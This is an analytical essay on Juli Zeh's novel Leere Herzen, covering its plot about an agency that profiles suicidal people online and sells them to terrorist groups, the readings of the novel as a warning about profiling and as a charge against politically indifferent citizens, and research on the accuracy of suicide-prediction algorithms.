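# Juli Zeh's novel "Leere Herzen" (Empty Hearts): profiling, prediction and political indifference

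## The novel, its author and its plot

*Leere Herzen* (in English *Empty Hearts*) is a political thriller by the German novelist and lawyer Juli Zeh. Luchterhand published it in November 2017. It is set a few years later, in a Germany where a populist party has won an election and is gradually dismantling the democratic state. The main character, Britta Söldner, runs a suicide prevention practice in Braunschweig, a mid-sized city in the north. The practice does treat its patients, and many recover. But Britta and her business partner find them by searching the internet for people who want to die, and they sell those who are still suicidal after treatment to groups that need people to carry out attacks.

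A Dutch translation followed in 2018, and Nan A. Talese published John Cullen's English translation on 20 August 2019. *Empty Hearts*, a notice in New Books in German that recommended the novel to foreign publishers, lists three meanings of the title: a terrorist organisation in the plot, a pop song about suicide that the characters keep hearing, and a generation whose old ideals seem to have lost.

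### Juli Zeh

Zeh, born in Bonn in 1974, studied law in Passau and Leipzig, took a doctorate in European and international law, and also trained at Leipzig's institute for creative writing. Her first novel, *Adler und Engel*, appeared in 2001. She had campaigned for data protection well before 2017. She wrote a polemic against the surveillance state with Ilija Trojanow (*Angriff auf die Freiheit*, 2009) and joined a protest outside the Federal Chancellery, photographs of which appear in a thesis on her public role (Richter, 2016). On 12 December 2018 the parliament of Brandenburg elected her to the state's constitutional court under her legal name, Julia Barbara Finck. Landtag Brandenburg's *Sechs neue Gesichter* (2018) gives the term as ten years from 2019. The post is honorary, with a monthly allowance, and she still held it on 8 May 2026, when she signed a decision of the court (Verfassungsgericht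 des Landes Brandenburg, 2026). Her latest novel, *Pony Show*, came out in October 2026. ORF's *Juli Zeh vor großem Publikum* describes it as a courtroom drama about a publisher suspected of murder.

Zeh wrote *Leere Herzen* before she became a constitutional judge, so her work as a judge didn't inform the novel. That work may still make her uniquely qualified to write about how democracies fail, as the Estonian novelist Rein Raud thinks (Raud, in *Rein Raud reviews Empty Hearts by Juli Zeh*).

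She had also written an earlier dystopia, *Corpus Delicti*, which began as a play in 2007 and became a novel in 2009 (in English *The Method*). It is set in a German state that has made health the highest duty. Peschel (2018), in *Juli Zeh*, recounts that a chip in each citizen's arm records whether its wearer has exercised enough, and that the authorities analyse household waste water for forbidden substances. Alt (2021), in *Verkörperungen der (Ohn-)Macht bei Juli Zeh*, groups *Corpus Delicti* and *Leere Herzen* with the earlier *Spieltrieb* (2004) as critical studies of how modern political power controls and disciplines the human body. In *Corpus Delicti* the state collects the data and uses it to punish people, whereas in *Leere Herzen* a private firm with a staff of two collects data for profit and the state leaves it alone.

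### Germany in 2025

Accounts of the novel disagree about when it is set. New Books in German gives 2022, while the Complete Review's *Empty Hearts* gives 2025. The text supports 2025. The epigraph in the Dutch edition (Zeh (2018), in *Lege harten*) credits the song "Empty Hearts" to the debut album of a singer named Molly Richter, dated 2025. In the first chapter Richter, who is twelve, is the new star of the season, so the action can hardly be set earlier. Kirkus Reviews (2019) estimates that about eight years have passed since Angela Merkel resigned as chancellor, which also gives 2025 if she left around the time the book came out.

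The reviews differ on how Merkel left office. Kirkus Reviews has her resigning, whereas Barrelhouse's *Empty Hearts, by Juli Zeh* has the extreme right voting her out. The Concerned Citizens' Crusade (CCC; in German the Besorgte-Bürger-Bewegung, or BBB) now governs under Regula Freyer. The party campaigned on a promise to make the country lean, and it does so through what it calls efficiency packages, sets of measures that abolish democratic bodies to save money. As Zeh's *Empty Hearts* opens, the government is introducing the fifth package, which abolishes regional inquiry commissions, parliamentary advisory boards and oversight committees. Few voters could describe these bodies, which presumably makes them easy to cut. Freyer's people announce the large savings directly to the public's smartphones in short posts called "Snaps".

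Abroad, the European Union is breaking up, and Britain and France have left. Carol Rollie Flynn, a former director in the CIA's Counterterrorism Center who reviewed the translation (Flynn, in *Empty Hearts*), adds that Sweden and Spain have movements to leave and that the United States and Russia have agreed to dissolve the United Nations. There has also been a second financial crisis.

Some things have improved in the novel's future, though. Trump and Putin have ended the war in Syria. American isolationism stopped Israel's settlement policy, which led almost by accident to a two-state solution and a peace treaty. A trade war between Europe and the United States then made the Middle East a profitable market for American goods, and the region began to prosper. Islamist terrorism is no longer a global problem, and the Islamic State has shrunk to what the novel, in a passage that the Complete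 Review quotes, calls "a handful of decadent warlords". Zeh's Germans are doing well, some of them better than before, and people whom Britta's friends despise have fixed much of what the politicians of the 2010s promised to fix. But the characters have lost politics, religion, a sense of community and the belief that the world could improve.

The decline of Islamist terror also sets up the plot. Attacks in the country have become rare, and one supplier is behind nearly all of them, so an attack that the supplier knows nothing about is alarming.

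### The Bridge

That supplier is Britta's agency, the Bridge (Die Brücke). The sign on its door offers psychotherapy, life coaching and "ego polishing", but few people come in because of it. Babak, an Iraqi refugee and gifted programmer, has written Lassie, a program that searches the open and the dark web for suicidal people and scores them from 1 to 12. The agency approaches the ones it wants, and Britta puts them through twelve stages of tests, some of them brutal, with a surprise stage at the end for those who get that far.

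The tests serve as both therapy and selection. Most candidates discover during them that they want to live, and go home with new enthusiasm. Britta's family and friends, who think she runs an ordinary practice, like to remind her that she succeeds with more than ninety per cent of her patients. For the few who remain, the tests serve as quality control, because a customer who pays for an attacker does not want one who changes his mind. The therapy is hard to distinguish from the selection, and Britta has no commercial reason to distinguish them.

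Britta's customers have ranged from Greenpeace to the Islamic State, according to Kirkus Reviews. Business has been very good in the past year because of Frexit and the Free Flanders and Catalonia First! campaigns, so nationalists are evidently customers too. Britta imposes strict rules on everybody, which keep the business secret and the number of victims low. New Books in German describes the agency as Britta might herself, saying that it has stabilised the sector and reduced casualties, and that the arrangement suits everyone. The authorities have not interfered in more than ten years, and late in the novel another character asks Britta whether she ever wondered why.

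Britta Söldner's surname is German for "mercenary", though she does not look like one. She lives with her husband Richard and their seven-year-old daughter Vera in a concrete cube with large windows, chosen because it is practical and easy to clean. She thinks medium-sized towns suit the century because they have everything, but not too much of it. She earns most of the family's money, while Richard cooks, makes jokes and runs a start-up that has not yet made a profit. He does not know what his wife sells and, as Flynn observes, is not particularly curious. The couple's closest friends are Knut, a playwright still waiting for his breakthrough, and Janina, who types for freelancers and dreams of an old house in the country.

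### From Leipzig to the safe house

The trouble starts when Britta sees the evening news at the end of a dinner with these friends. Police have stopped an attack in the cargo area of Leipzig/Halle airport. One suspect is dead, the other is in custody, and nobody knows which group sent them. Britta reacts as a professional, wondering why anyone would attack freight, how the police arrived so fast and so heavily equipped, who filmed the scene and gave the footage to the media, and why one of the men survived. Babak telephones the same evening to calm her down and says the attack probably has nothing to do with them.

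He is right in the sense that the Bridge did not supply these men. When Babak runs their data through Lassie, their scores are so low that the agency would never have noticed them. (Raud takes the attackers for former patients of Britta's, which is inconsistent with those scores.) But somebody sent them, and the explanation Britta and Babak like least is that a competitor has entered the market, one with poor judgement about people and no interest in the Bridge's rules.

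Then an investor, Guido Hatz, contacts Richard, whom investors have mostly ignored so far, and puts a large sum into his app, Smart Swap. Richard is delighted, but Britta is not, because Hatz knows a good deal about her and her work. He introduces himself as her guardian angel and advises her to take a break and live off her husband's success for a while. He also turns out to be the driver of a white Toyota pickup that she has been seeing too often. Whether he means all this as a bribe, a threat or real protection, Hatz wants Britta to stop working.

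She carries on, and a young woman named Julietta comes to the door. This is unusual because the Bridge has few walk-in clients and almost never deals with women. Julietta is certain she wants to die. Lassie gives her an extraordinarily high score, and she passes one stage after another without wavering. Babak already has a dependable candidate, a man called Marquardt, but Julietta impresses him far more. Britta, who normally keeps her distance from the people she tests, bonds with her.

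By now Britta and Babak are nervous enough to have moved Lassie out of the office, so burglars who break in do not get the program. They do take the files on the candidates, which the two had disguised and left in plain sight, and the disguise will not delay them for long. This is arguably worse than losing Lassie would have been, because a thief with the program would still have to find and test people, and the files cover people the Bridge has already found and tested.

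Britta, Babak and Julietta go into hiding in a safe house, and Britta leaves behind her carefully arranged home and routines. She begins to lose control of events and of herself. The three also learn who is pursuing them. Penguin Random House (2019), in its description of the English edition, identifies the pursuers as a new terrorist organisation, the Empty Hearts, unlike any group that Britta and Babak have dealt with. The Bridge's usual customers buy a single attack to further a cause, but the Empty Hearts have broken the agency's monopoly because they are planning a coup against the CCC government. The plan draws Britta in. She despises that government, but it was elected, and the Empty Hearts mean to remove it by force.

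### Two terms for what follows

Profiling means inferring a person's traits or likely behaviour from data about them. Lassie profiles people by using what they have left on the internet to calculate a number for how much they want to die.

Post-democracy is the British sociologist Colin Crouch's term for a state in which elections and parliaments continue but citizens have little part in decisions. In *Postdemokratie revisited*, Crouch recalls how he developed the idea from a pamphlet for the Fabian Society, *Coping with Post-Democracy*, into a book he wrote in 2003.

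The term "post-democracy" suits Zeh's Germany, but the novel's reviewers do not use it. Raud comes closest, describing a society "still democratic on the surface" that has moved further and further from what democracy once was, but does not mention Crouch. Flynn, Kirkus Reviews and the Complete Review do not mention him either. The term also does not fit perfectly, because in Crouch's post-democracy the institutions survive but lose their substance, whereas the CCC is abolishing some of them outright, with a press announcement and a figure for the money saved. It might be more accurate to say that the novel begins in a post-democracy and that the efficiency packages are leading the country out of it, towards something with even fewer institutions. Voters still have the right to object, but most of those Zeh describes have stopped using it.

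Readers who focus on Lassie and the stolen files can take *Leere Herzen* as a warning about profiling, and about what happens when a program can find the most vulnerable people in a country and its owners can sell them. The novel can also be read as an accusation against citizens who stopped caring about politics while they could still have changed it. That reading emphasizes Britta's clean house and her contempt for the news, and treats the program as more of a plot device.

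## The reading as a warning about profiling

The Bridge starts with what people write online and ends with a person it can sell. Anyone who reads *Leere Herzen* as a warning about profiling has to examine the steps in between and how much of that process the program actually carries out.

### From search to sale

Zeh continues the comparison with a dog when Lassie searches the web. The program runs ahead, "nose to ground, sniffing the corners, both bright and dim, of human communication". It links the traces it finds, presumably so that remarks a person makes in different places count towards the same score.

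Babak has tinkered with the program, Lassie, for years, but the twelve-point scale is Britta's. Britta has a commercial interest, and she decides what counts as wanting to die, and what separates an 8 from a 9, before Lassie reads any text. Flynn thinks the program looks for the right mix of suicidal leaning and altruism, although Zeh's description of the scale mentions only suicidal tendencies. If Flynn is right, the program is already searching for attackers, because altruism would matter to a customer who wants somebody to die for a cause but not to a doctor looking for people in danger.

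The Bridge then contacts the people it wants. The novel, as quoted by Alt, calls this "proaktive Akquise" (proactive acquisition), which sounds like a sales term. Lassie has no part in this step. Britta persuades the candidates to enter the programme, according to the blog Mal Warwick on Books.

The tests are highly standardised, and Alt counts thirteen of them, presumably including the surprise stage. They confront candidates with their wish to die, some psychologically and others physically. After each test, the candidate either continues or drops out.

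A customer pays a fee for each candidate who remains at the end, and the money is split between the Bridge and the dead person's survivors, according to a Publishers Weekly (2019) review of the translation. The payment to survivors may give an altruistic candidate one more reason to die. Mal Warwick on Books adds that the people who go home are often grateful enough to send large cheques, so the agency earns money whether its candidates live or die. Britta bought her concrete house with the Bridge's first income, and by the opening chapter she is planning to lend Janina money for a house too.

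Britta and Babak make most of the decisions, with little left to the machine. Britta defines the scale, she and Babak choose whom to approach, and Britta tests the candidates and sets the rules for customers. Lassie finds most of the candidates, and without it the Bridge would have only its few walk-in clients.

### Solutionism and the body

Alt, who writes mainly about the human body, gives the best support for the profiling reading. Alt starts from solutionism, the belief that technical procedures can solve social problems, and finds it throughout Zeh's Germany, where people are always aware that their devices make them locatable. This belief even affects their bodies. Babak has lost fifty kilos while working as a programmer and now treats his body, in the novel's words, like a valuable object.

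The Bridge is solutionist in two ways, on Alt's account. Lassie turns despair into a search problem, although a person's despair has causes that no search will remove. The tests then turn the question of whether someone wants to live into a series of yes-or-no decisions, like the ones and zeros in a circuit. A wish to die can come and go from week to week, and a procedure of this kind has nowhere to record that. (Lassie's own score is less crude, since it has twelve values.)

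The program's name, Lassie, supports the argument. The Lassie of film and television is a collie that rescues people, whereas Alt writes that Zeh's Lassie is a friend to Britta and Babak because it tracks down human capital and fetches it for them. Alt draws on a chapter about Lassie by Pia Bockermann (whose name Alt spells Brockermann) in Standke (2020), *Schriftstellerin, Juristin, Zeitgenossin*, a collection of essays on teaching Zeh's work. The chapter's title calls technology "man's best friend", followed by a question mark in brackets. Bockermann calls the agency a "Terrordienstleister" (terror service provider).

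The candidates Lassie finds become merchandise. Alt describes the attackers' bodies as both weapons and goods, and much of the plot fits this description. The Bridge keeps files on its candidates like a warehouse inventory. Like medical files, the stolen files can embarrass or harm the people in them, but they are also worth money to a competitor, which makes them much more dangerous to those people.

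Alt's most original idea is that the body acts as a "glitch" in this system. In electronics, a glitch is a brief stray pulse that can make later parts of a circuit switch when they shouldn't. Unlike a bug, which is a mistake in the program's code, a glitch comes from the hardware, and in people the hardware is the body. Throughout the novel, Britta has stomach pains, sleeps badly and grows more nervous as events stop making sense to her. The pains go away once she feels in control again, at a point where Alt thinks she is acting wrongly, so they are not a reliable moral warning.

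The glitch fits Britta better than it fits her candidates. Britta wants her tests to measure a candidate's resistance to dying. She has built the procedure around the part of people that they can't control, and it seems to work well.

Alt is more convincing on the flight from Braunschweig. Britta, Babak and Julietta take every precaution, but they still need sleep, food and shelter, so they leave what Zeh calls an "Energiespur" (energy trail) in the data network. Their pursuers can now treat them much as the Bridge treated its candidates. Hiding Lassie is no easier, because the program needs electricity, an internet connection and a safe place that somebody has to keep visiting. Here Alt quotes the media theorist Friedrich Kittler's claim that "there is no software." A thriller needs some way for the villains to find people in hiding, so perhaps one shouldn't conclude too much from the episode,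 but it does show that Britta and Babak, who made their living from other people's data, can't protect their own.

### How good is Lassie?

Publishers Weekly calls the profiling program in *Leere Herzen* the "never-wrong Lassie". If that is right, the danger in the novel comes from a program that works, whereas warnings about profiling often concern mistakes, such as an innocent traveller ending up on a watch list. Zeh offers three pieces of evidence about how well Lassie works, but none is as clear as Britta and Babak seem to think.

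The Leipzig attackers' scores are so low that the Bridge would have ignored them. Lassie could be right. Perhaps they did not much want to die and whoever sent them chose badly, which would fit an attack that failed and left one man alive in custody. But they did set out on what looks like a suicide attack, and a police force that relied on Lassie would have missed them both. Both interpretations can be true, because the score measures how much people want to die and does not directly measure whether they will attack anyone. People can join an attack out of conviction, under pressure or for money. The result is therefore evidence that Lassie can judge suicidal feeling but is a poor detector of terrorists.

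The program, Lassie, did not find Julietta. She came to the door, and Britta and Babak ran her data only afterwards. Either the search had missed a woman with one of the highest scores they had seen, or it had not reached her yet, or it did not cover women, with whom the Bridge almost never deals. Julietta then passes one test after another, but the agreement between her score and her tests is weaker evidence for the program than it seems. Britta devised both the scale and the test procedure, so if she is wrong about what a determined person is like, the same error could affect both.

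The Bridge's success rate of more than ninety per cent does not show whether Lassie's predictions are accurate. Suppose the Bridge takes in 100 people with high scores, and 92 go home wanting to live. The predictions may have been wrong for those 92, who would never have killed themselves, and the tests merely brought this out. Or the predictions may have been right for all 100, and the tests changed 92 minds. Some people may also have recovered on their own during the tests. Britta would see the same 92 people go home in each case.

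To find out more, Britta would need a comparison group of people with equally high scores whom the Bridge leaves alone, and she would have to count how many of them died. A researcher would find it hard to justify watching such people without offering help, and Britta would make no money from it. Without that comparison, the success rate doesn't show whether Lassie predicts badly or the programme heals people. When a patient occasionally "does something stupid", in Britta's words, her husband and friends console her by citing the ninety per cent success rate. The patients who die presumably include the ones she has sold, so her sales count as failures in that figure.

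### The base rate

The main obstacle to building such a program is the base rate, which is how common something is in a whole population. Suicide is rare, so it is very hard to predict, even with a test that sounds accurate.

Imagine a population of 1,000,000 people in which 120 die by suicide in a year. Imagine also a program that flags 80 per cent of the people who will die and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everybody else. (These accuracy figures are invented, and they are generous.)

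- The program catches 80 per cent of 120 people, which is 96, and misses 24.
- Of the other 999,880 people it flags 5 per cent, which is 49,994.
- It therefore flags 50,090 people, and 96 of them, or 0.19 per cent, are true cases.

That is about one in 520. The false alarms far outnumber the true cases because they come from a group more than 8,000 times as large. If Britta tested one flagged person every day, she would need 137 years to get through the list.

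Britta could approach only people with a score of 12. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms, but it also misses more of the people who are in danger. That is a serious problem for a real suicide prevention service, but not for the Bridge, which needs only a few candidates. A program that is much too poor for prevention might therefore still be good enough for Britta's business. This is probably the best argument that Zeh's premise is less absurd than it looks.

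Lassie still performs very well. Even if everyone who goes home is counted as a false alarm, nearly one candidate in ten is a true case, which is around fifty times better than the program in the example. To match that while catching the same 96 people, the invented program would have to cut its false alarms from 5 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because any test looks better when it starts with a group at higher risk. Lassie looks for a wish to die, which is more common than suicide, and it searches places where people with that wish are likely to gather.

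### Evidence from real prediction programs

The largest recent set of results shows how much the starting group matters. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. They excluded studies that were based on self-reports or looked only at suicidal thoughts. In the studies that followed a whole group over time to predict suicide, the programs flagged 45 per cent of the people who died by suicide and correctly cleared 95 per cent of the others. Only 6 per cent of the people flagged were true cases, even though about 0.7 per cent of these groups died by suicide within a year, far more than in the general population.

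Spittal and colleagues then calculated what programs of this quality would achieve in other groups:

| Outcome and group | Base rate in one year | True cases among the people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.06–0.10% |
| Suicide, after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 2.9–4.8% |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 11–17% |
| Self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 53–66% |

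They concluded that the programs are too inaccurate for screening and no better than the older risk questionnaires, which many clinical guidelines already advise against using. More than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died had been classified as low risk.

Other research can make prediction look more accurate. The meta-analysis *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* (2025) found an overall AUC of 0.84 for predicting suicide attempts. The AUC is the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen person who attempts suicide above a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A score of 0.84 is decent, but the AUC doesn't account for how common suicide attempts are, so a program can score well and still produce mostly false alarms. Results also depend on study design. The programs identified 82 per cent of cases in studies that compared known cases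 of self-harm with a selected group of other people, but only 46 per cent in studies that followed whole groups.

The research is also not very solid. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of their 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, and Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues complain in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* that there are too many unvalidated models.

One argument for using the programs anyway is that false alarms matter less when the response is cheap and harmless. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation in which a service that contacts patients and follows up was worth its cost even if the program caught only 17 per cent of cases, provided that it correctly cleared 95 per cent of other people. They object that everyone below the threshold would miss out on help that might have worked. Still, the simulation shows that how accurate a program needs to be depends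 on what will happen to the people it flags.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to Lassie, because the programs in these studies mostly used health records, whereas Lassie analyzes what people write. A recent post may be better evidence than a year-old diagnosis.

### Facebook's system

Facebook was already using software to look for signs of suicidal thoughts in posts and live videos when Zeh's novel came out. That same month, Rosen (2017) announced in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that the company was extending it. The software uses the words of the post and the comments underneath, since friends asking "Are you ok?" can be a strong sign that something is wrong. Employees review what the software finds and can alert the emergency services. Over the previous month, this had led to more than 100 wellness checks, in which first responders visit a person who may be in danger.

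Facebook left out the European Union. Rosen, a vice president of the company, cited "sensitivities" but would not discuss them, Fortune (2017) reported. Three years later Mosseri (2020), the head of Instagram, which Facebook owns, announced a limited version for Instagram in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*. Mosseri said that without the full system it was harder to put people in the EU in touch with local organisations and emergency services, according to the Irish Examiner's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK*. The company was still talking to regulators about privacy. According to an update of 14 April 2022 to Mosseri's post, the software now sent posts to human reviewers in Britain, as it did everywhere else outside the EU.

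The company, now called Meta, has not clearly said since then whether the EU is still an exception. *Suicide prevention*, Meta's current description of the system, mentions only "many countries". In Zeh's future the EU is falling apart, so Germans would presumably lose whatever protection EU privacy rules give them.

The system has grown. Meta (2026) reports that it made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in the previous year, but does not say how many of those people were in danger. Meta has also begun to search teenagers' conversations with its chatbot for signs of suicidal thoughts and to alert parents who use its supervision tools. A person checks each conversation before Meta sends an alert.

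Meta and the Bridge do much the same thing up to that check. A program goes through what people have written, picks out those who seem to want to die and passes them to somebody who decides whether to act. Meta admits that it will alert parents in doubtful cases and that some of them will worry for no reason. Many parents would accept that. At the Bridge, the people whom Lassie flags by mistake go through Britta's tests, and she counts them among her successes when they go home.

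## The reading as a charge against indifferent citizens

At the dinner that opens the novel, four friends hear that their government is abolishing its own oversight, and three of them would rather talk about something else. Readers who take *Leere Herzen* as an accusation against such people can find most of their evidence in this scene, in which Lassie doesn't appear.

### Sushi and federalism

Richard is making sushi, badly at first, and Britta is frying pasta and vegetarian sausage for the children. Knut reads from his phone that the CCC is introducing Efficiency Package Number Five. Janina clears her throat to make him stop, but he asks whether the government now wants to do away with federalism altogether. Richard replies calmly that he wouldn't put anything past them. Janina asks what kind of committees these were, and soon afterwards remarks that nobody knows what federalism is for.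 Even Knut is impressed by the savings, since this is taxpayers' money. (Britta doubts that he has ever paid any tax.)

Then Richard tries to end the discussion by saying "None of us voted Concerned Citizens" and asking what they are even talking about. He seems to think that people who didn't vote for a government have no further business with it. His remark also leaves open whether the four voted at all. Britta can dimly picture herself in a voting booth, marking her ballot with conviction, but she no longer knows when that was.

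Britta thinks Knut doesn't understand that politics is like the weather: it happens whether or not anyone watches, and only idiots complain about it. When he keeps scrolling, she puts on music to signal that the conversation is over.

Britta is partly right that people have no influence on politics, because one dinner guest's attention will not save an oversight committee. But her own work contradicts her. It requires her to follow politics a little, and she has earned a great deal from groups that want to break up states. Since she sells attackers to political movements, she can hardly believe that nobody has any influence. At most she can hold the much bleaker view that voters have none.

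Britta also keeps most political news out of her home. Babak wrote a hack that lets people delete the apps preinstalled on their phones, and he gave it to Britta and Richard. Knut didn't want it and still reads the government's Snaps. Britta forbids her daughter to watch television, so Britta learns about the Leipzig attack only because the girls have broken the rule. The girls have spent the evening defending a toy shopping mall against aliens, shouting "Collateral damage!" as they kill all the customers, and the adults hardly react.

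The only person at the table who follows the news is Knut, whom Britta considers a bit of a wimp and probably not very intelligent. This is easy to miss because the narration stays close to Britta's point of view and reflects her low opinion of him. Donahue (2024), in *"Paradigmatic" Novels of Political Strife*, examines the same technique, called narrated monologue, in two of Zeh's other novels, *Unterleuten* (2016) and *Über Menschen* (2021). A character's thoughts appear in the third person, so readers can easily mistake the character's prejudices for the judgement of a neutral narrator, or of Zeh herself. The comparison with the weather is Britta's opinion, and the scene gives readers several reasons to doubt it.

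Donahue thinks Zeh's main target in those two novels is the attempt to live entirely outside politics, even though some characters also hold objectionable political views. In *Unterleuten*, for example, a failed sociologist who once wanted to change the structure of society moves to a village and campaigns for a rare bird. Janina, who dreams of wooden floors, clay walls and no electronics, would fit in there. Britta finds that dream absurd, but her own concrete house is a similar retreat from politics.

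### The vote and the washing machine

Late in the novel, Britta comes to believe that people like her, not the CCC's extremists, are to blame for the state of the country. In a passage that the Complete Review quotes, she says that she never voted for the CCC, never grumbled about Europe and never joined an online firestorm. She did her own thing and thought she was too good for the news. Freyer came to power by winning votes, whereas Britta's best friend (presumably Janina, whom the opening chapter describes that way) had concluded that, in theory at least, she would give up her vote for a washing machine. Britta looked down on her for it and thought her own arguments for doing nothing were better.

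The exchange makes some sense for an individual. A single vote almost never decides a national election, while a washing machine saves somebody hours of work every week, so anyone who considers only her own advantage should probably take the machine. But everybody else can reason the same way, and if most people do, the country will have few voters left.

Raud, in his review for the European Literature Network, makes the best case for this reading. He takes the novel's main question to be how far people are accountable for the turns their society takes. He argues that people can counter some threats only by acting together, but that many individual choices decide the direction of that effort. People who mind their own business and trust those in charge have therefore also made a choice, and have given up a responsibility that citizens must claim for a democratic society to work.

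This is a better answer to Britta than telling her that every vote counts. Raud only has to show that several million people like Knut could have made the fifth package politically difficult for the government, not that Knut could have stopped it by complaining. Britta's circle instead offers what Kirkus Reviews calls "dinner-party protest and numbed acceptance", neither of which threatens the CCC. It has an electoral majority or something close to one, and it only needs its opponents to stay at home. Each package also makes it harder for anyone who starts paying attention to catch up, because the CCC is abolishing bodies that exist to find out what governments do.

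The far-fetched premise is less of a problem for this reading than for a warning about technology. Kunicki (2021), in *Leere Herzen von Juli Zeh als eine philosophische Parabel*, treats the novel as a philosophical parable, in a collection about the return of the *res publica*, the idea of the state as a public matter. A parable's premise doesn't have to be plausible as long as readers recognise themselves in the story, and educated people who complain about the government over a good dinner could well do so.

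One can object that Britta's friends are reacting to the CCC and did not cause it. In Flynn's account, the party takes control and dismantles democracy, and weary citizens turn inward in response. That may be true of many Germans in the novel, but it isn't true of Britta. She is sure only that her memory of the voting booth dates from before the refugee crisis, Brexit and Trump, and long before the CCC's rise. On that chronology, she had lost interest by about 2015, while Merkel was chancellor and all the committees were still in place. Zeh's first readers, in November 2017, were living in the years when Britta had already stopped paying attention.

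Britta's admission is less convincing. She is right to include herself among the guilty, but she excuses the extremists for no clear reason. Regula Freyer's party wrote the efficiency packages, and its voters chose it. Citizens who failed to stop the party may deserve some blame, but the party and its voters surely deserve more.

Her list of faults is also selective. The *Los Angeles Times*, in a line reprinted in Consortium Book Sales & Distribution's *About People*, distinguishes people who "capitalize on a bad situation" from people who do nothing and hope that it will go away. Janina belongs to the second group. Britta belongs to both, but in this passage she confesses only to doing nothing, mentioning the newsfeeds she ignored and leaving out the people she sold. Ignoring the news is much easier to confess to than running the Bridge, and a reader who admires her honesty here may be judging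 her too leniently.

Barrelhouse finds Zeh's message about complacency muddled and sees nothing particularly profound in Britta's realisation that she has betrayed her younger self. The realisation isn't profound, since most people who stop following politics know that they have stopped. But the argument doesn't depend on Britta being a deep thinker. Her shallowness arguably makes it stronger, because she needed a conspiracy and a flight from her own home to reach a conclusion she could have reached in everyday life.

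### The coup

By then Britta can no longer avoid taking a political side, because the Empty Hearts plan to overthrow the government. The group has plenty of money, apparently from a multimillionaire in Berlin, according to Mal Warwick on Books. This may well be the antagonist Alt calls Enrico, whose name Alt takes as a sign of strength and power. Alt also hears "Hearts" in the surname of Guido Hatz, Britta's self-appointed guardian angel, and infers that he belongs to the group.

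Raud explains the dilemma through the washing machine. He asks whether, if most of the silent majority would happily give up their political rights, the only way to save democracy might be to abandon the idea of it. Somebody who answers yes has a case for the coup. The CCC is using an election victory to remove the institutions that could restrain it. Voters may eventually be unable to remove it from power, and anyone who waits for proof of this will have waited too long. German law recognises a version of this argument in Article 20 of the Basic Law, the constitution, which gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available.

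That last condition is a serious obstacle for the plotters. Freyer won an election, and in 2025 Germans still have the right to vote her out, even if few of Britta's friends seem eager to use it. A secret group with a rich backer answers to nobody, and nothing obliges it to restore the committees once it has power. The coup would also leave the citizens as they were, because other people would again have settled the country's future while Janina looked at houses. The plan is as solutionist as the Bridge in that respect, because it treats a shortage of engaged citizens as a technical problem that a few well-placed attackers can fix.

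The reviewers avoid revealing what Britta does, but judging by their hints, she most likely stops the coup and leaves in office a government that she despises. According to the Complete Review, her choice amounts to trying to save the world, but it does not promise to improve the overall situation, "certainly not immediately". Barrelhouse compares the ending to that of *Heathers*, a 1988 film whose heroine is drawn into her boyfriend's murders but stops him from blowing up their school. Alt writes that Britta ends up affirming the existing system.

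Afterwards her stomach pains are gone, and in a sentence Alt quotes from near the end, she agrees with everything for the moment. Her agreement is uncomfortable to read because she has just blamed herself for years of going along with things.

Alt argues that in the final dilemma Britta does something morally wrong, though under compulsion, and gets over her discomfort by relying on a subjective and problematic conviction. Alt doubts that she has developed morally at all, because her political actions serve only to secure and extend her own power. There is good evidence for this, since the Empty Hearts are Britta's competitors as well as the government's enemies, and defeating them also removes the only rival the Bridge has ever had. Alt even finds the pattern in the similar-sounding names of the men who work for Britta or pass through her tests (Babak, Djawad and Marquardt), as if she saw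 each of them mainly as a function.

But Alt criticises both Britta's motives and her choice, and Britta may have chosen correctly even if her motives were selfish. The Complete Review comes closest to defending her, calling her solution "right" on some level and praising Zeh for not making the right choice obvious. A fuller defence might be that stopping the coup leaves Germans with a bad government but protects their chance to vote against it, which is more valuable than Freyer's government itself. If the coup went ahead, people would die and Germans would lose that chance for as long as the plotters liked.

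Zeh describes the general problem in *Fragen zu "Corpus Delicti"* (2020), a book of questions and answers about her earlier dystopia. She says politics can try to make things better, which is dangerous, make them worse, which is reprehensible, or keep them as they are, which is senseless. Doing nothing, she adds, is not an option either. She also thinks good intentions lead to catastrophe even more than bad ones do. She doesn't mention *Leere Herzen* here, but the argument fits the coup well. The plotters may sincerely want to improve the country, which is the dangerous course, and Britta's choice keeps it as it is. The defence of Britta works only if someone then uses the chance she has preserved, and Britta, who agrees with everything, seems unlikely to do so.

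### Without Lassie, or with better citizens

The two readings disagree about what would have to change for the harm to stop. One way to compare them is to imagine removing the program while leaving everything else in place, and then the reverse.

If Babak had never written Lassie, the Bridge would have had to rely on its few walk-in clients, and many desperate people would have been safer. But the CCC would still have won its election, and Knut would still be reading out the fifth package. The Empty Hearts might still have found attackers too, since their men in Leipzig had such low scores that nobody using Lassie would have picked them.

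Now suppose that Lassie existed but Britta's circle had cared about politics, known what an oversight committee does and protested when one disappeared. The CCC might have lost the election, or at least had to move more slowly. Someone might also have asked why the authorities left a strange little practice in Braunschweig alone for more than ten years. Even Richard might have asked his wife about her work.

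Political engagement would not have solved everything, however, because the Bridge's customers are among the most politically committed people in the novel. Rowohlt Theater Verlag's *Leere Herzen*, which describes the stage version, says Green Power is fighting for a better planet, "one without humans". Mal Warwick on Books says such groups turned to terrorism once the peaceful outlets for protest had closed. The dates don't quite support this, because the Bridge was already in business around 2015, before the CCC was in government and could close them. Some of the customers have also lost their convictions. Barrelhouse cites Hassan, Britta's contact in the Islamic State, who worries more about his access to Netflix than about jihad. A country full of committed people could still contain buyers for what Britta sells, and a program that finds suicidal people would still be dangerous there.

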